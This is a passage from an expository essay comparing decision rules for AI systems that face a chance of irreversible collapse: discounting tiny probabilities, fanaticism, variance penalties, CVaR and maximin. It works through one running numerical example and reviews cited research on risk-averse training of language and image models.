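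Tarsney also shows that the ceiling does not stop tiny probabilities from dominating decisions. In practice, people usually choose between slightly different chances of a disaster that could happen anyway, rather than between perfect safety and a tiny risk. Suppose the background risk of collapse is 10%, and one project would lower that probability by one in a million. If a good future is worth 100 and collapse 0, the project is worth 0.0001 in expected utility. Another project would certainly improve everyone's life, but the world is already so near the ceiling that the improvement adds less than 0.0001. The system would choose the first project, which may be right, but people adopt a ceiling to avoid this sort of choice.

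Tarsney then proves that no acceptable rule can always prefer a sure improvement to a sufficiently small shift in probability. Suppose there are a million equally likely states of the world. Each step brings disaster in one more state, a one-in-a-million shift, and makes things slightly better in all the others. A rule that always prefers the sure improvement favours every step. After a million steps, disaster has struck in every state, so the outcome is certain to be worse than the starting point. A sensible rule must prefer the starting point to that outcome, so a rule that also favours every step has circular preferences.

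### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another proposal is to round very small probabilities down to zero, in which case Pascal would not hand over his ten livres. Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends it however good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

Discounting probabilities below a threshold to zero can be dangerous when the outcome is collapse. If the threshold is above one in a million, the system will accept a one-in-a-million risk of collapse for any gain, every time. If the risks are independent, the chance of collapse reaches 50% after about 693,000 such choices. A system that made a thousand of them a day would reach that point in less than two years. Defenders of discounting reply that one should assess similar choices together. That would help here if the designer could say in advance which choices belong together.

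The threshold also creates odd results for risks close to it. The system would ignore a collapse risk slightly below one in a million but fully count one slightly above, so it might sacrifice a lot for a tiny reduction that crosses the line. The answer can also depend on how finely the outcomes are described. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, ten years of happy life could be described as one likely outcome or as a great many slightly different ones, each too improbable to count. They consider a better version, tail discounting, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. Tail discounting doesn't depend on how finely outcomes are described, but it keeps the sharp threshold.

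Kosonen's main objection is that agents that ignore tiny probabilities can be led to pay and get nothing in return. Her argument also applies to collapse. Suppose an AI system ignores probabilities below one in a million. It has a two-in-a-million chance of facing a choice between leaving things as they are and taking a gamble with a 49% chance of collapse and a 51% chance of a trivial gain. If the choice never arises, the system gets the trivial gain anyway.

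If the choice does arise, the system will refuse the gamble because 49% is far above the threshold. Beforehand, however, the overall chance that a plan to gamble ends in collapse is 49% of two in a million, or 0.98 in a million, which the system rounds to zero. The plan then appears to offer the trivial gain at no risk, so the system prefers it to refusing. Since the system can predict that it would later reverse this choice, it will pay a small fee to lock the gamble in, though it could have had the same plan for free by sticking to it. Philosophers call this kind of trap a money pump.

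The usual defence against money pumps is to make a plan and keep to it. Kosonen argues that this makes things worse here, because the system would have to go through with a gamble with a 49% chance of collapse for almost no benefit. Even someone who does not mind losing the fee should be troubled that the system would choose to lock in the gamble.

### Accepting recklessness

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, because he finds the alternatives worse. On this view, the system should take a one-in-a-million risk of collapse whenever the gain is above the small amount already calculated. It should also accept a 999,999-in-a-million chance of collapse if collapse scores 0 and success is worth more than 100 million points.

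Most people find the second verdict absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, citing an experiment in which jurors given fingerprint evidence were just as likely to convict when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces a dilemma. Either their ranking of two gambles can change when every value in both is multiplied by the same number, or it is extremely sensitive to minute differences in probability.

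Monton argued that a human life is too short for long-shot bets to average out. Wilkinson answers that countless people make moral decisions, and that across all of them the rare successes would eventually make up for the failures. This reply is weak in the case of collapse, because everyone shares the same loss and nobody can make the later bets needed to raise the average.

Russell examines two of the arguments for fanaticism and finds neither persuasive. One, from Beckstead and Thomas, relies on the idea behind the Egypt objection, that things nobody can affect should make no difference to a ranking. Russell shows that this idea, in full generality, leads to a contradiction. Let W be a St Petersburg game that pays in happy lives, and let X and Y be games with the same odds but with every prize one life smaller. W is better than either X or Y, so two copies of W, one here and one in a distant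 galaxy, should be better than X here and Y there.

But an extra coin toss can link X and Y. On heads, X pays 1 and Y pays 1 less than twice the result of W. On tails, they swap. Each game still has the right odds, and together they always pay twice the result of W, which is what two copies of W pay. The two combinations pay the same in every case, so neither can be better. Russell finds that restricted versions of the principle still support fanaticism when combined with stronger assumptions elsewhere, and he leaves open whether fanaticism is true.

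A designer who is unsure which theory is right can still end up with a reckless objective. Suppose the designer hedges by taking a weighted sum of several theories' utilities, with a positive weight on each. If even one theory has no upper limit on utility, the sum has none either, as Beckstead and Thomas show, and the combined objective is reckless. Giving that theory a smaller weight only means that a gain must be larger before it dominates the sum.

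Tarsney suggests letting preferences be incomplete, so that a system need not rank a sure improvement against a tiny shift in probability. It could take either option, as long as it never contradicted an earlier choice. In the example with a million states, this would stop the system from going all the way round the circle, but the system could still take 999,999 steps and refuse only the last, by which time disaster would have struck in all but one of the states. Tarsney accepts that this might be unreasonable, but does not think it obviously irrational.

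## Does penalising variance guard against collapse?

A designer who distrusts expected value can keep the same values and charge each option for how widely its outcomes spread. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. The rule is

score = mean − λ × variance,

where the designer chooses λ, a number that is zero or more. A larger λ makes the rule more cautious, and with λ at 0 the score is the expected value again. The economist Harry Markowitz developed this approach for share portfolios in the 1950s, and it became standard in finance. Machine learning researchers use it too, and *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) adopts this formula as the objective for a learning agent's total reward.

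### Scoring the three options

If an option has probability p of ending in collapse, with value 0, and otherwise succeeds with value s, its variance is p(1 − p)s². The variance is 0 for Hold, about 12.1 for Cautious and 441 for Bold.

| λ | Hold | Cautious | Bold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 109.8 | 142.6 | Bold |
| 0.1 | 100 | 108.7 | 102.9 | Cautious |
| 1 | 100 | 97.8 | −294 | Hold |

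As λ rises, the choice changes from Bold to Cautious at about 0.087 and from Cautious to Hold at about 0.82. These thresholds depend on the units. If the designer scored today at 1 instead of 100, λ would have to be 100 times as large to produce the same choices.

The table looks much like the earlier one for L, and when collapse is rare the two methods do nearly the same thing. The penalty is then close to λ × p × s², which is the amount by which expected value would fall if collapse scored −λs² instead of 0. With λ = 0.1, collapse counts as −1,210 under Cautious and −2,250 under Bold. The same collapse counts for almost twice as much under Bold only because Bold's success would have been better.

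### Rejecting a better option

Suppose a fourth option pays 100 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.01. It can never turn out worse than Hold. Its mean is 101 and its variance is 99, so with λ = 0.1 it scores 91.1, and the rule ranks it below Hold. With a 1% chance of only 5 extra points, it would score slightly above Hold. Any prize of more than about 10 extra points puts the option below Hold, because the variance grows with the square of the prize, while the mean grows only linearly.

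Karl Borch, a Norwegian insurance theorist, turned this defect into a general objection in 1969. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates it with two lottery tickets. Each has a 50% chance of losing 5. Otherwise ticket A pays 25 and ticket B pays 45, so B is better. But A has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225, while B has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. With λ = 0.025 both score 4.375, and with any larger λ the rule ranks A first.

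Borch showed how to build such a pair of gambles whenever someone treats two different combinations of mean and variance as equally good. The gambles have exactly those means and variances and differ only in the size of the prize. He kept teaching mean-variance analysis but warned students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

### Ranking certain collapse first

Penalising variance can rank guaranteed collapse above an even chance of avoiding it, because variance measures uncertainty and a guaranteed outcome has none. If collapse is certain, the mean, the variance and the score are all 0. A coin toss between collapse and Cautious's success of 110 has a mean of 55 and a variance of 3,025, so with λ = 0.1 it scores −247.5.

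The problem begins well before the odds are even. The scores below are for an option worth 150 if it succeeds, again with λ = 0.1.

| Chance of collapse | Score |
|---|---|
| 2% (Bold) | 102.9 |
| 7% | −7.0 |
| 53% | −490 |
| 90% | −187.5 |
| 100% | 0 |

A system choosing between a 7% chance of collapse and certain collapse would choose certain collapse. Once the chance of collapse passes about 53%, raising it further improves the score, so the system would have a reason to make collapse more likely. Raising λ to get more caution also makes this fault appear at lower chances of collapse. With λ = 1, the value at which the rule finally selects Hold, Bold scores below certain collapse.

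### When variance is a fair measure of risk

Johnstone and Lindley think Borch went too far in concluding that no sensible preferences can depend on mean and variance alone. Quadratic utility, u(x) = 2ax − x², does depend only on these, because its average is 2a × mean − mean² − variance. But it peaks at x = a, so any further increase in x lowers utility.

David Baron used this in 1977 to answer Borch. If someone with quadratic utility considers the two tickets equally good, their utility peaks at 35, halfway between the prizes of 25 and 45. Borch's examples cannot arise if every possible outcome is below the peak.

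In the running example, the peak must then be at 150 or higher, and 150 is the most cautious choice. On that curve, today has a utility of 20,000, Cautious's success has 20,900, Bold's success has 22,500 and collapse has 0. Bold still comes first, with an expected utility of 22,050, and would beat Hold until its chance of collapse reached 11%. So a quadratic utility that avoids Borch's objection still ranks Bold first as long as collapse scores 0.

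The rule also works when every option's outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), because the mean and variance describe that distribution completely. If the utility function is also exponential, u(x) = 1 − e^(−κx), ranking options by expected utility is exactly the same as ranking them by mean minus κ/2 times variance.

Bold's outcomes are far from a bell curve. Their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 21, so collapse is exactly seven standard deviations below the mean of 147. Bold's chance of collapse is one in fifty, whereas an outcome that low on a bell curve has a probability of about one in a trillion.

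An even chance of 126 or 168 has the same mean (147) and variance (441) as Bold, so the two score the same at every λ. But Bold risks collapse, while this gamble is certain to improve on today. Any λ large enough to put Hold above Bold therefore also puts Hold above the harmless gamble.

Uncertainty about which situation one is in can also mean that outcomes don't follow a bell curve. A firm's earnings might follow one bell curve if it wins a lawsuit and another if it loses, and Johnstone and Lindley point out that the combination is generally not a bell curve. Baron's defence was that investors can ignore such combinations, because a risk-averse investor does better by dividing money between two assets than by letting chance pick one. But nobody can divide humanity's future between a world that keeps its agency and one that has lost it.

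Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, note that a score based on exponential utility comes close to one based on mean and variance when risk aversion is near zero. More exactly, κ times the typical deviation has to be small, as it is for small gambles. With κ = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 0.1, an even chance of 99 or 101 is worth about 99.9 under either rule. Under exponential utility, however, Bold is worth only as much as a sure 19.6 and Cautious a sure 34.5, so that rule would choose Hold. The mean-variance rule gives Bold 102.9 and chooses Cautious.

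The gap between the two also appears in language-model training. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, train models on several criteria at once, such as the accuracy and completeness of a medical answer, and penalise unevenness across the criteria rather than across possible outcomes. Their main method uses a soft minimum, an exponential formula that gives the weakest criteria more weight and resembles a variance penalty only when the scores are close together. They also tried an explicit variance penalty, which, with a coefficient of 1, ranks an answer scoring −1 on both of two criteria above one scoring −1 and 3. This is Borch's problem again, and the soft minimum avoids it. At the end of training on medical questions, the soft minimum scored higher on average than the variance penalty for the smallest and largest of three models (0.154 to 0.023 and 0.217 to 0.153) and slightly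 lower for the middle one. Results varied a good deal between runs.

### Repairs

Economists who answered Borch suggested removing obviously inferior options before scoring the rest. An option is inferior if another option is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Johnstone and Lindley see nothing wrong with this first step. It would remove Hold when the 1% chance of 200 is available, and certain collapse when the coin toss is available.

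But small changes to the options defeat it. If the fourth option pays 99.99 instead of 100 when the prize does not come, it no longer beats Hold at every level. The fourth option then scores about 91.1 and loses to Hold, so the chance of the prize is given up to avoid a possible drop of 0.01 points. Likewise, if people are slightly more comfortable under the certain collapse, so that it is worth 1, the collapse survives the first step and is chosen over the coin toss, because it scores 1 and the coin toss scores −247.5.

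Another repair is to penalise only outcomes below the mean, using one of a family of measures that Wang and Chapman describe, called semideviations. The simplest version replaces variance with downside variance, which counts squared distance from the mean only for outcomes below it. Another version subtracts a weighted standard semideviation, which is the square root of downside variance. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2000), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, showed that this version never ranks an inferior option higher, provided the weight is at most 1.

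*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) makes a different change. It keeps the ordinary score for any option whose best outcome is at most 1/(2λ) above its mean, since more is always better within that range. For other options, it cuts the high outcomes down until the option fits the range, then scores the result. The paper proves that this is the most cautious extension of the original rule that never penalises an improvement.

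The table compares the four rules, with λ = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the semideviation.

| Option | Variance | Downside variance | Semideviation | Monotone mean-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cautious | 108.7 | 108.7 | 106.4 | 108.7 |
| Bold | 102.9 | 103.8 | 126.2 | 102.9 |
| 100, with a 1% chance of 200 | 91.1 | 100.9 | 100.005 | 100.03 |
| Even chance of 126 or 168 | 102.9 | 125.0 | 132.2 | 128.5 |
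| Even chance of 110 or collapse | −247.5 | −96.3 | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Certain collapse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalising only downside variance allows the 1% chance of 200 but still ranks certain collapse above the coin toss. It also leaves Bold's score almost unchanged, because 98% of Bold's variance comes from the collapse. The semideviation gets both comparisons right, but it ranks Bold first even at the highest weight allowed under Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's guarantee. A weight of 2.3 would put Bold below Hold, but it would also put certain collapse above any option with more than about a 19% chance of collapsing to a score of 0.

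The designer could instead measure shortfalls from a fixed point, such as today's 100, and subtract λ times the average squared shortfall. Improving a possible outcome then always raises the score. This rule is expected utility with collapse valued at −10,000λ instead of 0, so choosing λ is another way of choosing L.

Monotone mean-variance does best in the table, since it passes both tests and still chooses Cautious. However, gains above the cut-off don't raise an option's score. For an option with a 10% chance of collapse, the cut-off is 50, so a success worth 60 scores the same as a success worth 150. CVaR disregards good outcomes even more. The coin toss between 110 and collapse scores only 2.5, which is less than a certain collapse comfortable enough to be worth 3.

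Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, object to this indifference. Given four equally likely payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or of 1, 2, 3 and 5, the monotone rule with λ = 1 caps payoffs at 2.5 and so scores both lists equally. In their version, every extra unit of payoff adds at least a minimum amount to the score, so the second list scores higher. The designer has to choose both that minimum and λ in advance, and nothing known about collapse determines either number.

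### Planning over many steps

So far each option has been a single choice with known odds, but a system that learns from experience has to estimate the variance, and it can easily miss rare events. After 1,000 independent trials of an option with Cautious's risk, there is a 37% chance that the system has seen no failures and so estimates the variance as zero. People could not run such trials if the failure were collapse.

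Penalising variance makes planning hard even when the odds are known. Computer scientists model a sequence of choices as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state partly by chance. To maximise expected value, the agent can work backwards from the last step and consider only its current state. Variance can't be split into steps this way, because how much one reward adds to it depends on all the others. Reducing variance can even mean refusing reward after good luck. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the agent can then choose a reward of 0 or 1. The only way to get zero variance is to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1. This behaviour is related to the way plans can reverse over time.

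Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any plan achieves a given mean without exceeding a given variance. Unless P equals NP, which remains an open question, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. It turns this problem into a decision process that, half the time, ends at once with a reward of 0. Otherwise the agent goes through the list and chooses, for each number, whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so finding a zero-variance plan means solving the original problem.

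They also gave algorithms that find approximate answers. The running time of these algorithms can grow with the size of the largest reward, not just its number of digits, so scoring collapse at minus a billion could make planning very slow.

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, developed a practical method for problems with a fixed number of steps. They guess the mean and measure spread around that guess. If the agent keeps track of its past rewards, this turns the task into an ordinary planning problem. They solve that problem, replace the guess with the resulting plan's mean, and repeat until nothing changes. In a four-period investment problem, starting guesses from 2 to 20 all led to the best plan.

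The method always reaches a local optimum, a plan that no small adjustment improves. Xia and Yu prove that it finds the best plan overall when the choices form a continuous range and both rewards and changes of state are linear. Their inventory example did not meet these conditions, and the method found only local optima there.

A sudden, irreversible collapse isn't linear either, and the method can go wrong in the running example. With λ = 0.1, starting from Bold gives a guess of 147. Measured around 147, Bold scores 102.9, Cautious −29 and Hold −121, so the method stops at Bold, even though Cautious has the higher true score. If it starts from Hold, it stops at Hold.

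## What does averaging only the worst cases (CVaR) do?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) scores an option by its average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. The designer chooses α, for example 5%. At α = 100%, CVaR is the expected value. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the single worst outcome, which is the score maximin uses.

### Defining the worst cases

The exact definition uses quantiles. The u-quantile of an option, written q(u), is the smallest value z for which the chance of getting z or less is at least u. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to α:

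CVaR = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q(u) du.

Bold scores 0 in its worst 2% of cases and 150 in the rest. Its worst 5% therefore combines the 2% that end in collapse with 3% that succeed, for an average of (2 × 0 + 3 × 150) / 5 = 90.

A common shorter definition averages all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. The two definitions agree when outcomes vary smoothly but can differ when an option has only a few possible outcomes. Bold's 5% quantile is 150, so the shorter definition would include every case and give 147, the ordinary mean.

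In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that gives the same number without sorting the outcomes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use it in this form, with slightly different symbols:

CVaR = max over t of { t − (1/α) × E[(t − Z)₊] }.

Z is the option's uncertain outcome and t is a trial threshold. (t − Z)₊ is the amount by which the outcome falls short of t, or 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over all cases. For Bold at α = 5%, the best threshold is 150. The outcome falls short of it by 150 in 2% of cases, so the average shortfall is 3. Dividing by 0.05 gives 60, and 150 − 60 = 90, as before. The formula is useful in training because a system can adjust t and its own behaviour together.

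Now take any option that pays G if all goes well and has a probability p of collapse, worth 0. For thresholds between 0 and G, the expression in the formula equals t × (1 − p/α). If p is below α, this rises with t, so the best threshold is G and

CVaR = (1 − p/α) × G.

If p is at least α, the worst α of cases all end in collapse, so raising t doesn't help and CVaR is 0.

### How the tail level decides the answer

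| Tail level α | Hold | Cautious | Bold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 108.9 | 120 | Bold |
| 5% | 100 | 107.8 | 90 | Cautious |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 0 | Hold |

The choice changes from Bold to Cautious when α falls below about 7.2%, and from Cautious to Hold when it falls below 1.1%.

As long as p is below α, CVaR gives the same score as expected value with collapse scored at −G × (1/α − 1). At α = 5%, that is −2,090 for Cautious and −2,850 for Bold. Choosing α is therefore another indirect way of choosing L, the size of the loss from collapse. As with the variance penalty, collapse counts for more when success would have brought a larger gain.

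The mathematics does not determine α. Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for choosing it in any field that uses CVaR. Analysts usually follow a regulation or try several values, which in energy planning often range from 1% to 10%. In the running example, values in that range produce all three answers. Liu and colleagues also mention research that estimated α from people's choices in experiments, and suggest that future work could calibrate it similarly. But a person's α for ordinary gambles need not be the right one for a risk that everyone shares.

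### When collapse fills the tail

At α = 1%, Bold scores 0, as does an option with a 50% chance of collapse or one where collapse is certain. The score saturates once p reaches α, meaning it no longer depends on p. A system with this objective would gain nothing by cutting the chance of collapse from 50% to 2%. The score starts to rise only when the chance drops below 1%. For an option worth 150 if there is no collapse, each 0.1 percentage point reduction below that level adds 15 points.

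This is a serious fault if some risk of collapse exists whatever the system does. Suppose the background risk is 10%, success is worth 100 and α is 5%. A project that lowers the risk to 6% scores 0, the same as doing nothing, while one that lowers it to 4% scores 20. The designer could raise α above the background risk, but a large α also makes Bold acceptable.

Saturation can also make CVaR rank the wrong option first. At α = 1%, a guaranteed collapse comfortable enough to be worth 1 would rank above Bold, even though Bold has a 98% chance of avoiding collapse.

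On the other hand, saturation limits how much risk a large prize can justify. On the ladder of ever larger gambles described earlier, a system that maximises CVaR at α = 5% would stop at step 51, where the chance of collapse is 4.97%, because the next step raises that chance above 5% and reduces the score to 0. In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, the rule is timid rather than reckless. A designer who sets α at 5% should still expect the system to accept a risk of nearly 5% if the prizes are large enough.

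Machine learning researchers have run into saturation in practice. Many learning systems improve by gradient steps, which are small changes to behaviour in whichever direction raises the score. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a "tail barrier", which occurs when a system's worst results all have the same value and make up more than a fraction α of cases. Results above the threshold then don't count and results at the threshold contribute zero to the gradient, so small changes have no effect on CVaR and learning stops.

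*Return Capping* (2025) notes that this is most likely early in training, when a system still fails often. The usual remedy is to start with α at 100% and lower it gradually, but the system may then settle on the behaviour that is best on average and never find the safer one. For collapse, training would also start with an objective that favours Bold.

### Mixing CVaR with the mean

Another remedy is to combine CVaR with the ordinary average. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, use a mixture of this kind, which for payoffs is

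score = (1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 1% and w = 0.5, Cautious scores 104.4, Hold 100 and Bold 73.5. An option with a 50% chance of collapse and the same prize as Bold scores 37.5, and certain collapse scores 0. The mixture therefore rewards a cut from 50% to 2%, and a certain collapse worth 1 no longer beats Bold.

But the reward is oddly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. Cutting the chance of collapse from 50% to 2% adds 36 points, while cutting it from 1% to zero adds about 76. A system with the resources for only one of these cuts would choose the second.

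The mixture counts reductions in large risks, which pure CVaR ignores, but it removes the limit that pure CVaR puts on the ladder. The mean grows at every step and CVaR never falls below 0, so for any w below 1, a high enough step beats all the lower ones. The designer also has to choose w, not just α. With α fixed at 1%, the mixture selects Bold if w is below about 0.27, Hold if w is above about 0.91, and Cautious in between.

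### The axioms of coherence

The main theoretical argument for CVaR is that it is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies four axioms first proposed for finance. Majumdar and Pavone, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robots should follow them too. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The risk measure sets the size of the deposit, and the axioms say how it should behave:

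- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit, and the same goes for any other multiple.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

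CVaR for losses is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It satisfies monotonicity because raising losses can't lower any of the quantiles in that average. Adding a fixed loss to every case, or multiplying all losses by the same positive number, does the same to the average. CVaR is also subadditive. In the worst 5% of cases for two robots together, neither robot's average loss can exceed its average over its own worst 5%, so their combined CVaR can't exceed the sum of their separate CVaRs.

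Value at risk, an older measure from banking, is not subadditive. It is the quantile at the edge of the tail and doesn't measure how large losses are beyond that point. Suppose each of two robots has an independent 4% chance of a crash that causes a loss of 100. At the 5% level, each robot's value at risk is 0. But the chance that at least one crashes is 7.84%, so the pair's value at risk is 100. CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160.

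Value at risk would be a dangerous rule to use when collapse is possible. At the 5% level it scores Bold at 150, Cautious at 110 and Hold at 100, and Bold would score 150 even if collapse were worth minus a billion. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example in which value at risk ranks an option with a 20% chance of losing ten billion above another option, because its loss at the quantile is 1.99 and the other's is 2. International banking regulators replaced value at risk with CVaR in their 2014 guidelines on market risk.

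Majumdar and Pavone want a measure between the average and the worst case. Passengers would not be reassured to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average, but a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive. Their two additional axioms are that combining two costs doesn't reduce risk if the costs always rise and fall together, and that the deposit depends only on how likely each cost is. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different tail levels.

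This family includes expected cost, the worst case and the mixture of CVaR and the mean, so the axioms don't determine the choice between Bold, Cautious and Hold. Majumdar and Pavone leave open which measure to use and suggest learning it from how people judge risks in each application.

Parts of their argument also don't carry over to collapse. They assume that all costs are in money and can be covered by a deposit, but no deposit could make up for collapse. They defend subadditivity by arguing that one robot can compensate for another's failure, and they doubt that the axiom applies to tasks that can't be separated in this way. That doubt applies to collapse, because humanity has no second future to compensate for the loss of the first.

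CVaR also equals the worst average over a set of altered probabilities. A system that applies CVaR to a whole sequence of decisions may change its plans partway through.

### Why the tail is hard to measure

CVaR depends on rare cases, so estimating it takes many samples. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) explains that only a fraction α of a system's trial runs contribute to the standard training signal. At α = 1%, the system learns from ten runs in every thousand.

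Suppose a designer tests Cautious 1,000 times in a simulator and averages the ten worst results. The estimate is 110 if there are no collapses (about a 37% chance), 99 if there is one (about 37%) and 88 if there are two (about 18%). Hold scores 100, so the choice between Hold and Cautious depends on whether any collapse happens to occur in the test.

If no collapse occurs, collapse contributes nothing to the estimate. Even if the designer scored it at minus a billion, the estimate for Cautious would still be 110.

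A designer can instead ask for a bound that is very likely to hold given the number of samples. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, derive bounds of this kind. For n independent samples and 95% confidence, the margin of error in the probabilities is

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n).

If α is no larger than ε, the bound guarantees only that CVaR is no worse than the worst possible outcome, which is true of any option. To get a more informative bound, the designer needs about 600 samples at α = 5%, 15,000 at α = 1% and 1.5 million at α = 0.1%.

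With more samples, the bound still gives the worst possible outcome a weight of ε/α. After 60,000 trials of Cautious without a collapse, this weight is about one half at α = 1%. The designer could then be confident only that CVaR is at least 55, halfway between 110 and 0. If collapse scored −10,000, the lower bound would be about −4,945. The bound accounts for collapse even when the data contain no failures, because it depends on L, the worst score the designer has said in advance is possible.

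*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* saves samples by deliberately generating difficult conditions, so more trials fall in the tail. This works for a driving simulator, where programmers know that ice and heavy traffic are dangerous. It helps less with collapse, because a simulator can only produce the kinds of collapse its model of the world allows.

### CVaR in generative models

Developers already use CVaR to reduce the worst outputs of models that generate text or images. They commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a separate model learns from people's preferences to score responses, and training raises the average score. That average can be high even when a few responses are very bad.

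*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changed this procedure so that later stages of training used only the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. In one task, the small language model GPT-2 had to finish film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The scores varied by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between training runs. The risk-averse model also did better on two tests of toxic language, but it was slightly worse at predicting ordinary review text.

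Their method fixes α during training, but Liu and colleagues trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution later. They trained it at five tail levels from 10% to 90% and tested it at four levels in between. On a test covering 19 kinds of harm, where higher scores are safer, the worst fifth of this model's responses averaged 8.54, compared with 5.57 for a model trained only at α = 90%, which is close to ordinary averaging. Across the worst 80% of responses, the gap was much smaller, at 9.19 to 8.74. These results are for a very small model with 70 million parameters, and another model scored the responses instead of people.

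Liang and Yu instead leave the model unchanged and control its outputs. In diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps, they steered those steps to improve the worst 20% of results. On artificial data, the average penalty in the worst 20% fell from 1.34 with ordinary steering to 1.02. When they asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures of a cat, the steering clearly improved the worst 20% on a measure of how well the image files compress (from −89.7 to −78.4), but only slightly on a measure of beauty (from 5.52 to 5.53). The overall averages also improved, though Liang and Yu note that CVaR doesn't guarantee this.

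Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, set a limit on CVaR and filter responses to meet it. They generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts with the language model Llama 2 7B. One automatic classifier stood in for human judges of toxicity, and a less accurate one did the filtering. They used 60% of the prompts to find a cut-off for the filter that should keep CVaR below the limit with 95% confidence. On the remaining prompts, the average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of responses stayed within the limit. The guarantee applies only to prompts like those used to set the cut-off. A model could also meet any limit by refusing to answer, but there may be no similarly safe option when the risk is collapse.

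*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model, instead of choosing a single tail level. The goal is to make harm above any given level no more likely than it is for the reference. In the running example, Cautious and Bold would both fail if the reference were Hold, because they add some chance of collapse, but all three options would pass if the reference were Bold.

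The harms in these experiments are frequent and recoverable. Toxic replies appear in any large sample, and people can delete them and retrain the model. The experiments are therefore good evidence that CVaR can reduce bad outcomes that developers can observe many times, but they don't test it on an outcome that nobody has observed and that would allow no second attempt. Liu and colleagues, Liang and Yu, and Chen and colleagues all used tail levels of 10% or more, and at all of those levels an AI using CVaR would choose Bold.

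## When should the worst outcome decide (maximin)?

Maximin, the limiting case of CVaR, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. It chooses Hold, whose worst outcome is 100, because Cautious and Bold can both end in collapse, valued at 0.

Under maximin, Hold beats any option that could end in collapse, however unlikely the collapse or large the gain, even one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of collapse and a success worth a million points. The designer doesn't have to choose λ or α, and L hardly matters, because any score for collapse below 100 gives the same answer. But if Hold is unavailable, maximin ranks Cautious and Bold equally, even though Bold is twenty times as likely to end in collapse.

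### When every option can fail

The example assumes that Hold carries no risk of collapse. If Hold had even a one-in-a-billion background chance of collapse, all three options would have a worst outcome of 0 and would tie under maximin. Certain collapse would tie with them too, and a guaranteed collapse comfortable enough to be worth 1 would rank above all three.

Ranking tied options by their probability of collapse would put Hold first, then Cautious, then Bold. But this is a different rule because it needs probabilities, and maximin's appeal is that it works without them. Since every real option probably carries some chance of collapse, nearly every decision would also depend on the tie-break. The system would in effect be minimising the probability of collapse, which has the same drawback as an infinite penalty.

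*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) mentions another tie-break, which the political philosopher John Rawls used to compare societies. If the worst-off people in two societies are equally badly off, the tie-break compares the second-worst-off, and so on. It picks Bold when applied to the list of possible outcomes, because Bold's second-worst outcome is 150. It picks Hold when applied to a billion equally likely cases, because Hold ends in collapse in one case, compared with a million for Cautious. But dividing the future into equally likely cases requires already knowing the probabilities.

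### From statistics to justice

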